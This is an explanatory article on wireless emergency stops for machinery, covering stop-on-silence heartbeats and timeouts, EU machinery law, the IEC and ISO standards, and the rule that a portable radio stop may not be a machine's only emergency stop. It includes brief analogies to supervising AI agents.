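# Wireless emergency stops and stopping when the communication link is lost

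## What is a wireless emergency stop, and what changes when the wire is removed?

A wireless emergency stop is a portable control, usually worn on a belt or built into a handheld remote, that lets a person halt a machine by radio. Workers use them around cranes, mobile robots, driverless warehouse vehicles and other machinery that moves too far or too fast for anyone to reach a fixed button in time. Removing the wire changes how the stop must work, because a radio link can fail without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore make the machine stop whenever the expected radio signal goes missing. Any design of this kind, in machinery or in software, can be called "stop on silence".

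In ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard. The red button at the foot of an escalator is a familiar example. The stop must hold until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The design must also let people press the button without first having to weigh the consequences. An emergency stop supplements guards and other safeguards but does not replace them.

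### The wired button

A wired emergency stop contains a normally closed contact, which is a switch that conducts unless someone presses the button. Current flows through the contact to a relay (an electrically operated switch), and the motors can draw power only while that current flows. Pressing the button opens the contact, which cuts the current and stops the machine. According to IDEC's *What is an emergency stop switch?*, a guide from a maker of industrial switches, a disconnected wire also interrupts the current and prevents the machine from running. Almost any other fault in the wire has the same effect. If the contact instead closed when pressed, a broken wire would leave the machine running and the button unable to stop it.

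Real wired installations add checks. The trade magazine Control Design describes buttons with two redundant contacts and a safety relay that sends a low-voltage test signal through the wiring. The signal reveals a dropped wire or a contact block that has fallen off the back of the button, which could leave someone pressing a button connected to nothing. The button must also latch, and Control Design's *Standards guide the use of e-stops* gives the rule that it must not latch without opening the contact or open the contact without latching.

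Machines come to rest in different ways after the contact opens. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the electrical standards for machinery, sorts them into three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes the power at once, like pulling the plug on a food mixer. A robot arm stopped this way can leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains, because each joint brakes as fast as it can.
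- **Category 1** uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then removes it, as a tram driver brakes to a standstill before switching off.
- **Category 2** halts the machine and leaves the power on, like a car waiting at a red light with its engine running. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 may serve for a shutdown in the event of danger and category 2 may not.

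Each of these is meant to reach a safe state, which IEC (2025), in its draft second edition of the standard for radio controls, defines as a "condition which continues to preserve safety". A car parked with the handbrake on is in a safe state, but stopping the same car in the fast lane of a motorway would not make it safe. Stopping a robot abruptly can also be unsafe. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that suddenly cutting motor power to Spot, a four-legged robot, makes it drop. The company encourages a gentler setting in which Spot tries to stop and sit down before the power is cut, which amounts to a category 1 stop.

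### Silence as the stop signal

If a wireless emergency stop transmits only when somebody presses the button, the machine receives nothing while the button is unpressed, and also nothing when the battery is flat, the antenna has snapped, or the worker has stepped behind a steel rack. The machine keeps running, and the worker discovers the fault only on pressing the button. A wired stop button has the same flaw if its contact closes only when pressed, because a broken wire goes unnoticed. Repeating the stop message helps against a short burst of interference but not against a dead battery. An acknowledgement from the machine would let the worker see that the message had not arrived, but the machine would still be moving.

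A wireless stop can solve this by treating silence as a command to stop. The worker's unit transmits continuously, and the machine runs only while correct messages keep arriving. If a gap lasts longer than a set limit (the timeout), the machine stops. The messages do the job that the current did in the wire. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) requires this for machines under radio control.

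The standards call such equipment a cableless control system. IEC 62745, the standard for these systems, calls the operator's unit the remote station and the unit connected to the machine the base station (IEC, 2017). It distinguishes active stops from passive stops. An active stop occurs when the remote station sends a stop signal to the base station. A passive stop occurs when the base station receives no valid signal, for instance because of distance, battery failure or interference. A gym treadmill is roughly similar in that it stops when the runner presses the stop button or stumbles backwards and pulls out the safety key on its cord.

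A passive stop is not strictly an emergency stop, because it can happen without human action. This distinction affects how a machine may stop when the connection is lost. In its brochure on cableless controls, the Dutch industry association FME (2024) allows the control system to use a controlled stop instead of an emergency stop to avoid creating a hazard.

| Event | Wired button, normally closed contact | Radio button that only sends "stop" | Radio unit with a continuous signal |
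|---|---|---|---|
| Worker presses the button | Machine stops | Machine stops if the message arrives | Machine stops on the message or, if the message is blocked, at the timeout |
| Wire breaks or radio link fails | Machine stops | Machine runs on, fault hidden | Machine stops at the timeout |
| Worker's unit loses power | Does not arise: the contact needs no battery | Machine runs on, fault hidden | Machine stops at the timeout |
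| Interference with no danger present | Little effect | No visible effect, but the button may be useless meanwhile | Nuisance stop if the interference outlasts the timeout |

The last row shows the drawback of a continuous signal. It stops the machine for faults that would otherwise stay hidden, but it will sometimes also stop the machine when nothing is wrong. Cattron, a maker of industrial radio controls, tells machine designers in its *Safe-E-Stop Personal Safety System User Guide* (2023) to consider the risk of an unexpected stop.

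A cable also ties a stop button to one particular machine and keeps it always connected. A radio unit may link to the machine next door and leave its wearer without the protection they expect, so each message carries an address. A portable unit may also sit switched off in its charger while looking exactly like a working stop button. Cattron advises customers to keep unlinked units out of sight, for example by turning the charger to the wall.

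A wireless emergency stop lets a worker stop a machine from a distance. Cattron's *Cutting the Cord on Safety* argues that a fixed button becomes less useful as robots leave their fenced cells, because the person who needs it may be dozens of yards away or may have to approach the hazard to press it. Cattron sells wireless stops, but its point about distance is hard to dispute.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and dead-man devices

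The regularly repeated message is called a heartbeat. It shows that the sender and the link still work, and it need not carry any other information. The receiving end has a watchdog, a timer outside the process it supervises, which forces a stop or a reset unless it is refreshed in time. Similarly, a walker on a remote path might text a friend every hour (the heartbeat). The friend restarts a kitchen timer (the watchdog) at each text and calls mountain rescue if it rings.

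Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software emergency stop for its Spot robot. One or more programs must check in with the robot, which allows motor power only while every program has checked in within its timeout. For each check-in, the robot issues a new challenge, and the program must return it with every bit flipped. A wrong answer does not restart the timer, so a program stuck repeating an old message cannot keep the motors powered past its timeout.

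A robot can respond to missed check-ins in steps. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, begins to return on its own after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60.

A dead-man device permits operation only while somebody keeps acting on it, like the bar on a lawnmower handle that stops the engine when released. The belt-worn stop unit is not a dead-man device, because it sends its heartbeat whether or not anyone is touching it.

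Engineers grade how far they can rely on these functions with a Performance Level (PL, from a to e) or a Safety Integrity Level (SIL, from 1 to 3 in machinery). Both grades depend largely on the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures in which the stop would not work when needed. Neither grade measures how often the machine stops for no reason or whether the worker will notice the danger.

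The required safety level depends on the risk. The IEC draft requires each safety-related function of a radio control to meet at least SIL 1 or PL c and to tolerate a single fault. Cattron describes PL d as widely accepted where trained staff work with the machine, and SIL 3 as the choice where untrained people may encounter it or where a failure would have severe consequences.

### One worker, one robot

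Suppose a worker wears Cattron's belt unit near a wheeled warehouse robot that carries the base station. The base station's relays are in series with the robot's own wired stop button, so the radio unit acts as one more contact in the robot's safety circuit. The relays open when they lose power, so a dead base station also stops the robot. The base station continuously polls the belt unit, which replies. The robot's builder has chosen a category 1 stop.

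When the operator presses the button, the unit sends a stop signal, the base station opens its stop relays within 500 milliseconds, and the robot brakes to a standstill and loses motor power. This is an active stop, and also an emergency stop as ISO defines the term. When the danger is over, the operator releases the button and the relays close again, but the robot stays where it is until somebody resets it.

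Later she walks away with the unit still on her belt. When the signal weakens, the unit vibrates and shows a warning to reduce the range. The *Safe-E-Stop Personal Safety System User Guide* says this typically happens at 300 feet (about 90 metres). She keeps walking, the replies end, and the robot brakes to a halt as before, but this time the stop is passive. The base station also opens a second set of relays, which stay closed after a button press, so the robot's control system can use them to tell a lost link from a button press.

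She has 30 seconds to come back into range and restore the link with a button on the unit. If she doesn't, the base station disconnects every worker's unit. Somebody then has to press a reset button wired to the base station, and everyone has to link again before the robot can restart. Cattron stresses that all users must be accounted for during this recovery. This is sensible because a lost signal might mean that a worker has driven home with the unit or is lying under a pallet.

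On another day she ignores the low-battery warnings and the unit shuts down. The robot makes the same passive stop as when a worker is too far away, because in both cases the base station stops receiving replies. The unit cannot rejoin within 30 seconds with a flat battery, so the full reset follows.

At the end of a normal shift, she signs off with two timed presses of the off button, and the unit stops transmitting without stopping anything else. The robot can then keep running with no belt unit linked, which is one reason Cattron insists on at least one wired stop button in the same circuit. Without the sign-off, as Cattron's article notes, every shift change or battery swap would halt the system. But stopping when the signal is lost protects her only between linking and signing off, so the designers had to make signing off hard to do by accident.

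### Three failures

Three different kinds of failure can leave a machine without effective supervision, and a passive stop does not cover all of them.

**The link is lost.** The causes include being out of range, a dead battery, interference and broken hardware. This is the failure that a passive stop addresses, and in the example above the stop works without any action by the worker.

**The supervisor is absent or inattentive.** If the supervisor leaves the belt unit on a bench beside the robot and walks away, the unit still replies to every poll and the robot keeps working. The same happens if she stays but falls asleep. The heartbeat shows only that the unit has power and a working radio link. A dead-man device gives better evidence that someone is present, because a person has to hold it, but that person may not be watching the robot.

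A machine can misbehave while the wireless link is working. For example, a robot with a faulty sensor may drive towards a colleague while every message arrives on time, so no timeout expires to stop it. Somebody has to see the danger and press the stop button, which helps only if the part that carries out the stop still works. This favours using relays separate from the robot's main computer over a stop function inside the software that has gone wrong.

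Little of this logic depends on the machine having a motor. Spot's check-ins and timers are already software, and when they lapse, one of the actions Boston Dynamics offers is to mark a client's lease as stale. A lease is a permission that somebody has to keep renewing. An AI agent, meaning a system built on an AI model that takes a series of actions through software tools with little or no human input between them, also needs computing time, passwords and access to tools, all of which an operator could withdraw. If those permissions lapsed whenever the supervisor's signal stopped, would the agent halt as dependably as the robot does, and which of the three failures would that catch?

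## What must a machine do by law when the control signal is lost?

Until 20 January 2027, a radio-controlled machine sold in the European Union must stop automatically when it no longer receives correct control signals. A new regulation applies from that date. Its general rule on wireless control requires that losing the connection not make the machine dangerous, but does not mention a stop. Machines that travel under remote control must still stop, and a separate rule covers machines that drive themselves. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1, which is voluntary, adds practical detail, such as a warning before the link fails.

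### The automatic stop in the Directive

The present rule is in Directive 2006/42/EC. Its Annex I lists the safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine. Under section 1.2.1, if a machine has cableless control, "an automatic stop must be activated when correct control signals are not received", which includes loss of communication.

The machine must stop whenever it is not receiving a "correct" signal, even if its base station is receiving other signals, such as a garbled message or one addressed to the crane next door. The sentence sets no time limit or stop category. The manufacturer chooses both, subject to the rest of the section, which also forbids the machine to drop or eject anything it is holding. If a scrapyard crane loses its signal while holding a car with a lifting magnet, for example, it must stop moving but keep the magnet energised, because cutting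 all power would drop the car.

Each requirement in Annex I applies only to machines that present the hazard it addresses. A manufacturer therefore need not add an automatic stop to a machine that could not hurt anyone if it kept running.

### What the Regulation changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Directive and rewrites the sentence on radio control. Under the new section 1.2.1 of Annex III, "a failure of the communication or connection or a faulty connection" must not lead to a hazardous situation. The general rule no longer requires a stop, so the manufacturer can choose how to prevent the hazard.

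| Subject | Directive 2006/42/EC, Annex I | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless control (1.2.1) | Automatic stop when correct control signals do not arrive | No hazardous situation when the communication or connection fails or is faulty |
| Failure of supply (1.2.6) | Power supply only | Power supply and communication network connection |
| Remote-controlled mobile machinery (3.3.3) | Automatic, immediate stop on any of four triggers | The same four triggers |
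| Autonomous mobile machinery (3.2.4 and 3.3) | No specific rule | The machine performs its own safety functions and cannot operate while its supervisory function is inactive |

Some machines would satisfy one wording of section 1.2.1 and fail the other. Suppose a technician controls a fixed drainage pump by radio, and people work in the pit it keeps dry. The Directive's sentence requires the pump to stop when the link fails, but under the Regulation it may keep running if the manufacturer can show that this creates no hazard. Now suppose a crane loses the signal and immediately stops so sharply that its load swings into a scaffold. The crane has made the automatic stop that the Directive's sentence requires, but the lost connection has led to a hazardous situation, which the Regulation forbids.

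The new wording therefore gives manufacturers more freedom in how they handle a lost signal, but is stricter about the outcome. Compliance is also harder to check. An inspector can test for an automatic stop by switching off the remote station and watching the machine, but checking that no hazardous situation can follow requires judging the manufacturer's whole risk assessment. Most radio-controlled machines will probably still stop when the signal is lost, because a moving machine that nobody can command is usually a hazard in itself.

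The Regulation also extends Section 1.2.6, which in the Directive deals with failures of the power supply, to cover the "communication network connection". This includes wired networks as well as radio. An interruption, a fluctuation or the return of the connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A machine that suddenly starts moving when the network comes back would break this rule even if it had stopped correctly when the network went down.

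The section then lists points that need particular attention, and two of them affect how engineers can build a stop:

- **A stop already under way must finish.** If the machine has received a stop command, losing the network must not prevent it from stopping. A robot whose braking depends on a stream of instructions from a distant server would fail this test if the network dropped halfway through the braking.
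- **Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command".** A light curtain is a row of beams that detects a person stepping into a danger zone. If it reports to the machine over a network and the network fails, it can no longer protect anyone, so the machine has to stop. Stop on silence therefore survives here as a legal duty, although for sensors and not for the operator's remote control.

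The Regulation also requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances call for it, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazardous situation. The Directive does not state this requirement. If a machine stops when it loses the signal, jamming its radio link can cause a nuisance stop. Forging the operator's messages is worse because it can keep the machine running when it should have stopped. Both laws address forgery in part by requiring remote-controlled mobile machinery to respond only to signals from the intended control units.

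### Dates and amendments

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the Directive lapses on the same day. The Regulation as first printed gave the date as 14 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the Union had miscalculated several dates and corrected them within a week. Member states may not block the further sale of machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before 20 January 2027, so machines built to the two wordings will be in use at the same time for years.

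The Union chose a regulation this time to prevent national differences. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive takes effect through national laws. The Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, according to a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

Two later laws have amended the Regulation, and neither changes the rules on lost signals. The first, the only amendment listed in the European Union's consolidated text of 29 May 2026, adds procedures for approving machinery in a crisis. The European Union adopted the second, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in July 2026. It instructs the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission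 writes. Annex III also contains the rules on lost signals, so manufacturers of AI-controlled machines should check it again when the additions appear.

A third set of changes covers electronic declarations of conformity, digital instructions and fallback technical specifications. The compromise text on these is in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), and member states' representatives confirmed it on 26 June 2026.

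### Machines that travel under remote control

The flexible wording of section 1.2.1 gives little freedom to the makers of remote-controlled mobile machinery. A typical example is a mower that cuts a steep roadside bank while its operator stands at the top with a handheld remote. Section 3.3.3 requires such a machine to stop automatically and immediately, and to prevent potentially dangerous operation, in four situations:

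1. The driver loses control.
2. The machine receives a stop signal.
3. The system detects a fault in one of its safety-related parts.
4. The system detects no validation signal within a specified time.

These triggers are not new. The Directive's own section 3.3.3 contains all four in the same words.

The rule on a missing validation signal requires a passive stop, with a heartbeat and a timeout. The law doesn't set the length of the timeout, so the manufacturer has to specify it. The mower may keep running during a short loss of signal, but once the timeout expires, "immediately" means it must stop without finishing the strip it is cutting.

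A received stop signal triggers an active stop. The other two triggers, the driver losing control and a detected fault, cover some failures that a heartbeat misses. If the operator trips and lets go of the remote, the radio link may still work although nobody is steering. The law counts a person who guides a machine by remote control as its driver, so the driver has lost control and the mower must stop. Section 3.3.3 does not specify how the machine should detect this. A dead-man device could detect the released handle, and a tilt sensor could detect a mower that has started to slide. The fault trigger covers only detectable faults in safety-related parts.

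The mower must satisfy the general requirements of Annex III as well as section 3.3.3. It has to stop, and the lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, so a mower that stops and then slides into the road would not comply. Section 3.3.3 requires self-propelled machinery to slow down, stop and stay still on every gradient for which the manufacturer allows its use. It also exempts the travelling function from section 1.2.4, which normally requires a machine to cut the energy supply to its motors once it has stopped. A mower may therefore keep its drive energised on a slope if this is the safer way to hold it still.

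Under Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective in full, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

### Machines that drive themselves

The Regulation treats autonomous mobile machinery, such as a robot that weeds a field overnight, differently because nobody steers it. Under section 3.3, the machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is sending it orders. Section 3.3.3 requires the machine to work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or to do both if the risk assessment calls for it.

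The tablet provides what the Regulation calls a supervisory function, which autonomous mobile machinery must have "where relevant". It informs the supervisor about the robot and alerts him to dangerous or unforeseen situations. Section 3.2.4 limits his orders to stopping the robot, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and a safe state. He may give them only while he can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and while the protective devices are operational. Read literally, these conditions apply to the stop order too, so a supervisor relying on a camera would lose the remote stop if the camera failed, when he might want it most. Applying the conditions only to starting and moving the robot would have been more sensible.

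The section ends with a rule that the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. This resembles stop on silence but does not require a continuous heartbeat, because the Regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance". The mower needs a fresh validation signal within every timeout period, whereas the law sets no interval, validation signal or timeout for the weeding robot. The robot's supervisory function has to be active for as long as the robot works, but the supervisor does not have to watch all that time.

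The Regulation does not settle what should happen during a short loss of connection. Suppose the robot drives behind a barn and has no mobile signal for 20 seconds. On a strict reading, the supervisory function is inactive because no alert could get through, so the robot must stop. On a looser reading, the surveillance never had to be permanent, so the robot may continue. The strict reading fits the words "not able to operate" better, but it would make the robot depend on an unbroken connection, which the definition does not seem to require. Under either reading, the robot needs some way to detect that the function has become inactive, and the obvious way is a periodic check-in, or heartbeat. Manufacturers will therefore probably build one even though the law does not prescribe it.

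The weeding robot's timeout can be longer than the mower's, because a mower that loses its signal has nobody steering it. The weeding robot still has its fence or obstacle sensors and loses only its means of calling for help.

These rules do not apply directly to an AI agent that works only through software, because the Regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. But an agent that somebody checks a few times a day is more like the weeding robot than the mower. The law allows occasional supervision of the robot because other safeguards keep working when nobody is watching. Anyone who applied the same rule to software would have to provide equivalent safeguards.

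### What IEC 60204-1 adds

IEC 60204-1 is the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Bastiaans, van Leeuwen and Nagtegaal (2024), in *Cableless control of machinery*, the FME brochure, reproduce the text of clause 9.2.4.2 from the 2018 European edition, which adopts the international edition of 2016. The clause follows a failing link from the first sign of trouble to the restart:

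1. **Monitoring.** The system automatically checks, continuously or at suitable intervals, whether it can still control the machine. A light or a display shows the result.
2. **Warning.** If the signal weakens or the battery runs low, the operator receives a warning before control is lost.
3. **Stopping.** When the system has been unable to control the machine for a certain time, the machine stops automatically. A risk assessment of the application determines that time.
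4. **Restarting.** The return of the link does not restart the machine. Somebody has to take a deliberate action, such as pressing a start button.

Neither version of section 1.2.1 requires a warning before the signal is lost, although such a warning prevents many stops. A worker whose belt unit vibrates at the edge of its range can turn back before the robot halts. A warning also gives a crane operator time to put the load down while he can still control it.

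The clause explains how the manufacturer should calculate the timeout. The law requires only a "specified time", and only for mobile machinery. The calculation starts with how far the machine travels before it stops. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 1 metre during half a second without a signal, and then needs its braking distance as well. If a person might stand closer than the total, the manufacturer has to shorten the timeout, slow the robot down or keep people further away. IEC 62745 recommends an upper limit for the timeout.

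Under a note to the clause, a machine may first need to go to a predetermined state, for example by lowering a raised load, if stopping immediately would cause danger. The standard still keeps the automatic stop. So does ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, whose clause 6.2.11.8 repeats the Directive's sentence almost word for word. When the Directive lapses, these standards will still contain the duty that the Regulation's general rule has dropped.

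The clause also sets a stricter rule for restarting than the law does. Both the Directive and the Regulation normally allow a stopped machine to restart only when somebody deliberately starts it, but a machine in automatic mode may restart on its own if this creates no hazardous situation. Clause 9.2.4.2 has no such exception for a machine that stopped because it lost its cableless control. Bastiaans and colleagues add that reconnection must not set off any hazardous movement, such as an automatic return to the starting position, and must not reset an emergency stop.

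### Legal duties and voluntary standards in Europe and the United States

The Directive and the Regulation are law, and a manufacturer must meet their requirements to sell a machine in the European Union. IEC 60204-1 and ISO 12100 are voluntary, even though their clauses use the word "shall". They become binding when a manufacturer promises a customer to follow them or claims to comply with them.

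European law nevertheless gives manufacturers a strong reason to use standards. If a standard is harmonised, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another method, but then has to demonstrate its safety without that presumption. Under the Regulation, the maker of the drainage pump could keep the pump running after a lost signal, but could not cite clause 9.2.4.2 in support because that clause requires a stop.

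In the United States, the main federal rules on workplace machinery come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They bind employers, whereas the European rules bind the manufacturer before the machine reaches a workplace. OSHA's general rule on machine guarding, 29 CFR 1910.212, does not mention radio control. However, its rule on overhead and gantry cranes, 29 CFR 1910.179, requires any motion of a remote-operated crane to stop if the control signal for that motion becomes ineffective.

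NFPA 79, from the National Fire Protection Association, is the American counterpart of IEC 60204-1 and also covers cableless control. It is voluntary unless a contract or local code makes it binding. However, employers have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and in a federal case OSHA can use an industry standard such as this one as evidence that the industry had recognised the hazard.

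## Why may a portable radio stop not be the only emergency stop?

The red button on a radio unit looks ready to use even when the unit is off, out of range or linked to another machine. Suppose a visitor sees a worker's sleeve caught in a conveyor. He grabs a radio unit and presses the red button, but the unit is off. The conveyor keeps running while he works out what is wrong and looks for another button.

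A wired button bolted to a conveyor is much less likely to mislead a worker than a portable radio stop, because it needs no battery and its position shows which machine it stops. The standards therefore allow an emergency stop on a portable radio unit but require another one on the machine.

### The "sole means" rule

Emergency stop devices on a radio control must not be the "sole means" of starting a machine's emergency stop, according to a note in IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft second edition of IEC 62745. The note attributes this rule to IEC 60204-1. Bastiaans and colleagues quote clause 4.3.8 of ISO 13850 to the same effect. Under that clause, a machine with emergency stop devices on detachable or cableless control stations must also have at least one that is permanently available, for example in a fixed position. Their own guidance also requires that the fixed device not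 be part of the radio system and that the radio system be unable to override it.

Clause 4.1.1.2 of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires the emergency stop to be "available and operational at all times". A radio unit cannot meet this requirement alone, because its battery can run down and its operator can drop it out of reach.

Stop on silence is a good answer to the flat battery, because the machine can run only while a working unit is linked. But that unit may be in the operator's pocket on the far side of the machine, where nobody else can press its stop button. Under ISO 13850, stop buttons should also be where people are likely to need them. The clause that IDEC quotes gives entrances, exits and places where people intervene in the machine as examples, and one belt unit cannot be at all of them. Some machines also run at times with no radio unit linked, as the warehouse robot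 did after its operator signed off.

### Telling an active button from an inactive one

The fixed button gives the visitor a stop that works, but he may still reach for the dead radio unit first. Clause 4.3.8 therefore requires at least one of three measures against confusion:

- The button lights up and changes colour when it is active.
- A cover closes over the inactive button automatically. Where this is impracticable, the user may fit the cover by hand, provided that it stays attached to the unit.
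- The manufacturer provides proper storage for detached or cableless units.

The machine's instructions must state which measure the manufacturer chose and explain how it works. The clause accepts any of the three, although they do not protect equally well. Storage works only if somebody puts the unit away, and nobody had put away the unit the visitor found on the bench. A light or an automatic cover changes with the state of the unit, so it works even when the unit is left out.

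Clause 4.6.1 also requires all emergency stop devices to be active while a portable station controls the machine, so taking control by radio must not disable the fixed buttons.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the edition of IEC 62745 now in force, also requires the remote station to show when it is transmitting. The draft adds that the indication must remain until the transmission ends. This indication doesn't show that the intended machine is receiving, because the remote station may be transmitting while the machine is out of range. Both editions suggest in a note that the base station can send a confirmation back if the link works in both directions. A light that depends on this confirmation would show that the machine is receiving.

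### When the light is wrong

The lamp in an illuminated emergency stop button can fail. *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), a position paper from IFA, the German institute for occupational safety, considers how reliable the lamp has to be. Under clause 10.4 of IEC 60204-1, an active emergency stop button must remain red whether or not its light is on. IFA concludes that a lamp which makes the button red performs a safety function, so engineers must build and monitor it as one. A strict reading of the clause would instead rule out any button that loses its red colour when the lamp fails.

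The button may be lit but inactive, because the unit is off or has malfunctioned, or it may be active but unlit. IFA draws on a 2017 recommendation (sheet CNB/M/11.066) from Europe's notified bodies, the organisations that check certain machinery against EU law. According to the sheet, someone may press a lit but inactive button with no effect. Someone may also leave an unlit button alone although it works, which the sheet calls "a minor hazard".

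IFA accepts this ranking only for hand-held units. It assumes that the machine also has fixed emergency stops and that the hand-held button mainly serves the operator. For a stationary button, IFA treats the two faults as equally serious. The table shows how reliably the system must monitor the light and what must happen when it detects a fault.

| Fault | Button on a hand-held unit | Stationary button |
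|---|---|---|
| Lit but inactive | Same level as the emergency stop function; trigger the stop as rapidly as possible | Same level as the emergency stop function; trigger the stop as rapidly as possible |
| Active but unlit | One level lower, but at least PL c; trigger the stop | Same level as the emergency stop function; trigger the stop as rapidly as possible |

The stop must never create other hazards. If a hand-held unit has an emergency stop function at PL e, monitoring for a lit but inactive button must reach PL e, and monitoring for an active but unlit button must reach PL d. If the function is only PL c, both kinds of monitoring must reach PL c, because that is the minimum level allowed.

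These rules have drawbacks. If the lamp on an active button burns out, the machine stops even though its emergency stop still works. A lit but inactive unit may also have no link for sending a stop, and the machine then has to rely on its passive stop.

The light must be about as easy to recognise as an ordinary red button, even in direct sunlight. IFA considers visibility from 1 metre enough for a hand-held unit, compared with 5 metres for a stationary button. Lamps fade with age, so either they must stay bright enough for 20 years of operation or the plant must monitor their brightness. A hand-held unit that people also use in a fixed position must meet the stricter stationary requirements or have a fixed emergency stop right beside it.

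The notified bodies' sheet offers guidance on the outgoing Directive and does not appear in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), which lists the sheets for the new Regulation as of May 2026. However, IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), the product standard for emergency stop buttons, now covers the subject in a new annex of requirements for illuminated buttons, including those whose colour shows whether they are active.

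### "Stop" or "emergency stop"?

Peter Still, a member of the team that maintains IEC 60204-1, argues in the crane industry's Hoist Magazine that the stop button on a radio unit should not be labelled as an emergency stop. He quotes older wording of the standard that required a separate, clearly identifiable stop button on the radio unit but prohibited manufacturers from marking it as an emergency stop.

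According to Still, a trained operator already knows which button to press, so the label matters mainly to everyone else. Those people cannot tell whether the unit is on or which crane it belongs to, and may waste vital seconds pressing it. He writes that people worldwide understand red on yellow to mean that a button will always stop the machine. He suggests a red button on a black background for radio units.

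Still argues that anyone near a machine may need to stop it, and that the machine must be able to stop quickly without creating new risks. Some people object that bystanders should not press an emergency stop because an abrupt stop is dangerous on some machines, but Still considers such machines badly designed.

He also points out that a radio stop may be reset away from where it was pressed. A person who releases a latched wired button is standing where it was pressed and can check whether the danger has passed. With a radio unit, someone could press the button beside a trapped colleague, hand the unit to a supervisor and go for help, and the supervisor could release the button in an office without knowing why the machine had stopped.

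ISO 13850:2015 offers a reply to both concerns. It permits emergency stops on radio units, but clause 4.3.8 requires the fixed device and a measure against confusion. Clause 4.6.2 deals with the reset:

- Like the return of a lost link, the return of power must not reset an emergency stop.
- A reset must be impossible until somebody releases the latched button.
- If the user cannot observe the whole area that the button controls, the machine must also have at least one fixed reset device on or around it, so that somebody checks that the reason for the stop has gone.

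With a fixed reset device, the supervisor in the office could release the button but could not complete the reset from there.

Labelling the portable stop as an emergency stop can also save time. If an operator collapses beside a crane, a colleague may reach the unit on the operator's belt sooner than a button on the wall, and the familiar colours show where to press. The draft of IEC 62745 allows a portable unit to have either an emergency stop or what it calls a general safe stop.

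The emergency stop label seems justified if the unit's button visibly changes when it becomes inactive. If the only precaution is a storage rack, Still's plain stop button is the better choice, because a stranger is less likely to rely on it if somebody forgets to put the unit away.

### Several operators or several machines

Clause 4.12 of the draft IEC 62745 distinguishes four configurations: one remote station with one base station, several remote stations with one base station, one remote station with several base stations, and several of both. It sets additional requirements for several remote stations sharing a base station and for one remote station serving several base stations. The 2017 edition covers multiple remote stations in clause 4.12 and multiple base stations in clause 4.13. The draft combines both subjects in clause 4.12 and uses clause 4.13 for localization.

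Bastiaans and colleagues allow only one radio device to control a machine at a time, because two people steering the same crane could send it opposite commands. Stopping creates no such conflict, so when several people work around one machine, it is sensible to give one person the controls and everyone a stop button.

If three workers wear stop units around one robot and one of them presses her button, the other two cannot cancel the stop from their own units, because clause 4.6.2 requires somebody to release the button she pressed. With Cattron's belt units, the robot also stops if any one of the three links fails, so each extra worker adds another possible source of nuisance stops.

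A portable stop can also fail when one remote controls several machines, because the button may affect only the selected machine. Suppose an operator has selected the north of two overhead cranes while the south crane is still finishing a programmed movement. She sees the south crane heading for a ladder and presses the stop. If the button stops only the north crane, the south crane hits the ladder.

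In ISO 13850, a stop button's span of control is the part of the machinery it stops. If a selector switch changes that span, the operator has to remember which crane she selected to know what the button will stop. That fits badly with the rule that people must not have to weigh the consequences before pressing. Stopping every crane the unit can command would be easier to understand, but would cause more unnecessary stops.

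Clause 4.2.3 in both editions of IEC 62745 requires commands to affect only the intended station, for example by using an address code. The draft requires an automatic stop if the addressing develops a fault. Both editions describe factory-set codes as more robust than codes users can change, since nobody can alter them by accident. The standard's formula for undetected transmission errors multiplies the rate by the number of receiving base stations, so four cranes receiving commands from one remote have four times the error rate of one crane.

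Even a perfect address code only ensures that the stop message reaches the machine linked to the portable unit, but the operator may be standing beside a different machine.

### Phones and tablets

On a phone, an app draws the stop button on the touchscreen. An emergency stop needs what the standards call direct opening action, which means that pressing the button forces the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. In Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), specialists from the sensor manufacturer Sick conclude that a touchscreen may not serve as an emergency stop because it cannot provide this action. A touchscreen may also lose power, or somebody may reprogram it.

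Rebecca Stephenson of Gray Solutions, another contributor to the article, thinks touchscreen emergency stops may be technically feasible and that compliance depends on factors such as reliability and ease of use. Sick's specialists have the stronger argument, because even a very reliable touchscreen has no contacts for the user's finger to force apart.

The guidance by Bastiaans and colleagues covers devices not designed for machine control, such as phones and tablets. It allows an ordinary phone to change process settings, start a process once the machine is running, move the machine in manual mode and bring it to a controlled stop. Without additional measures, the phone may not initialise or reset the machine, start the system, set the operating mode or trigger an emergency stop.

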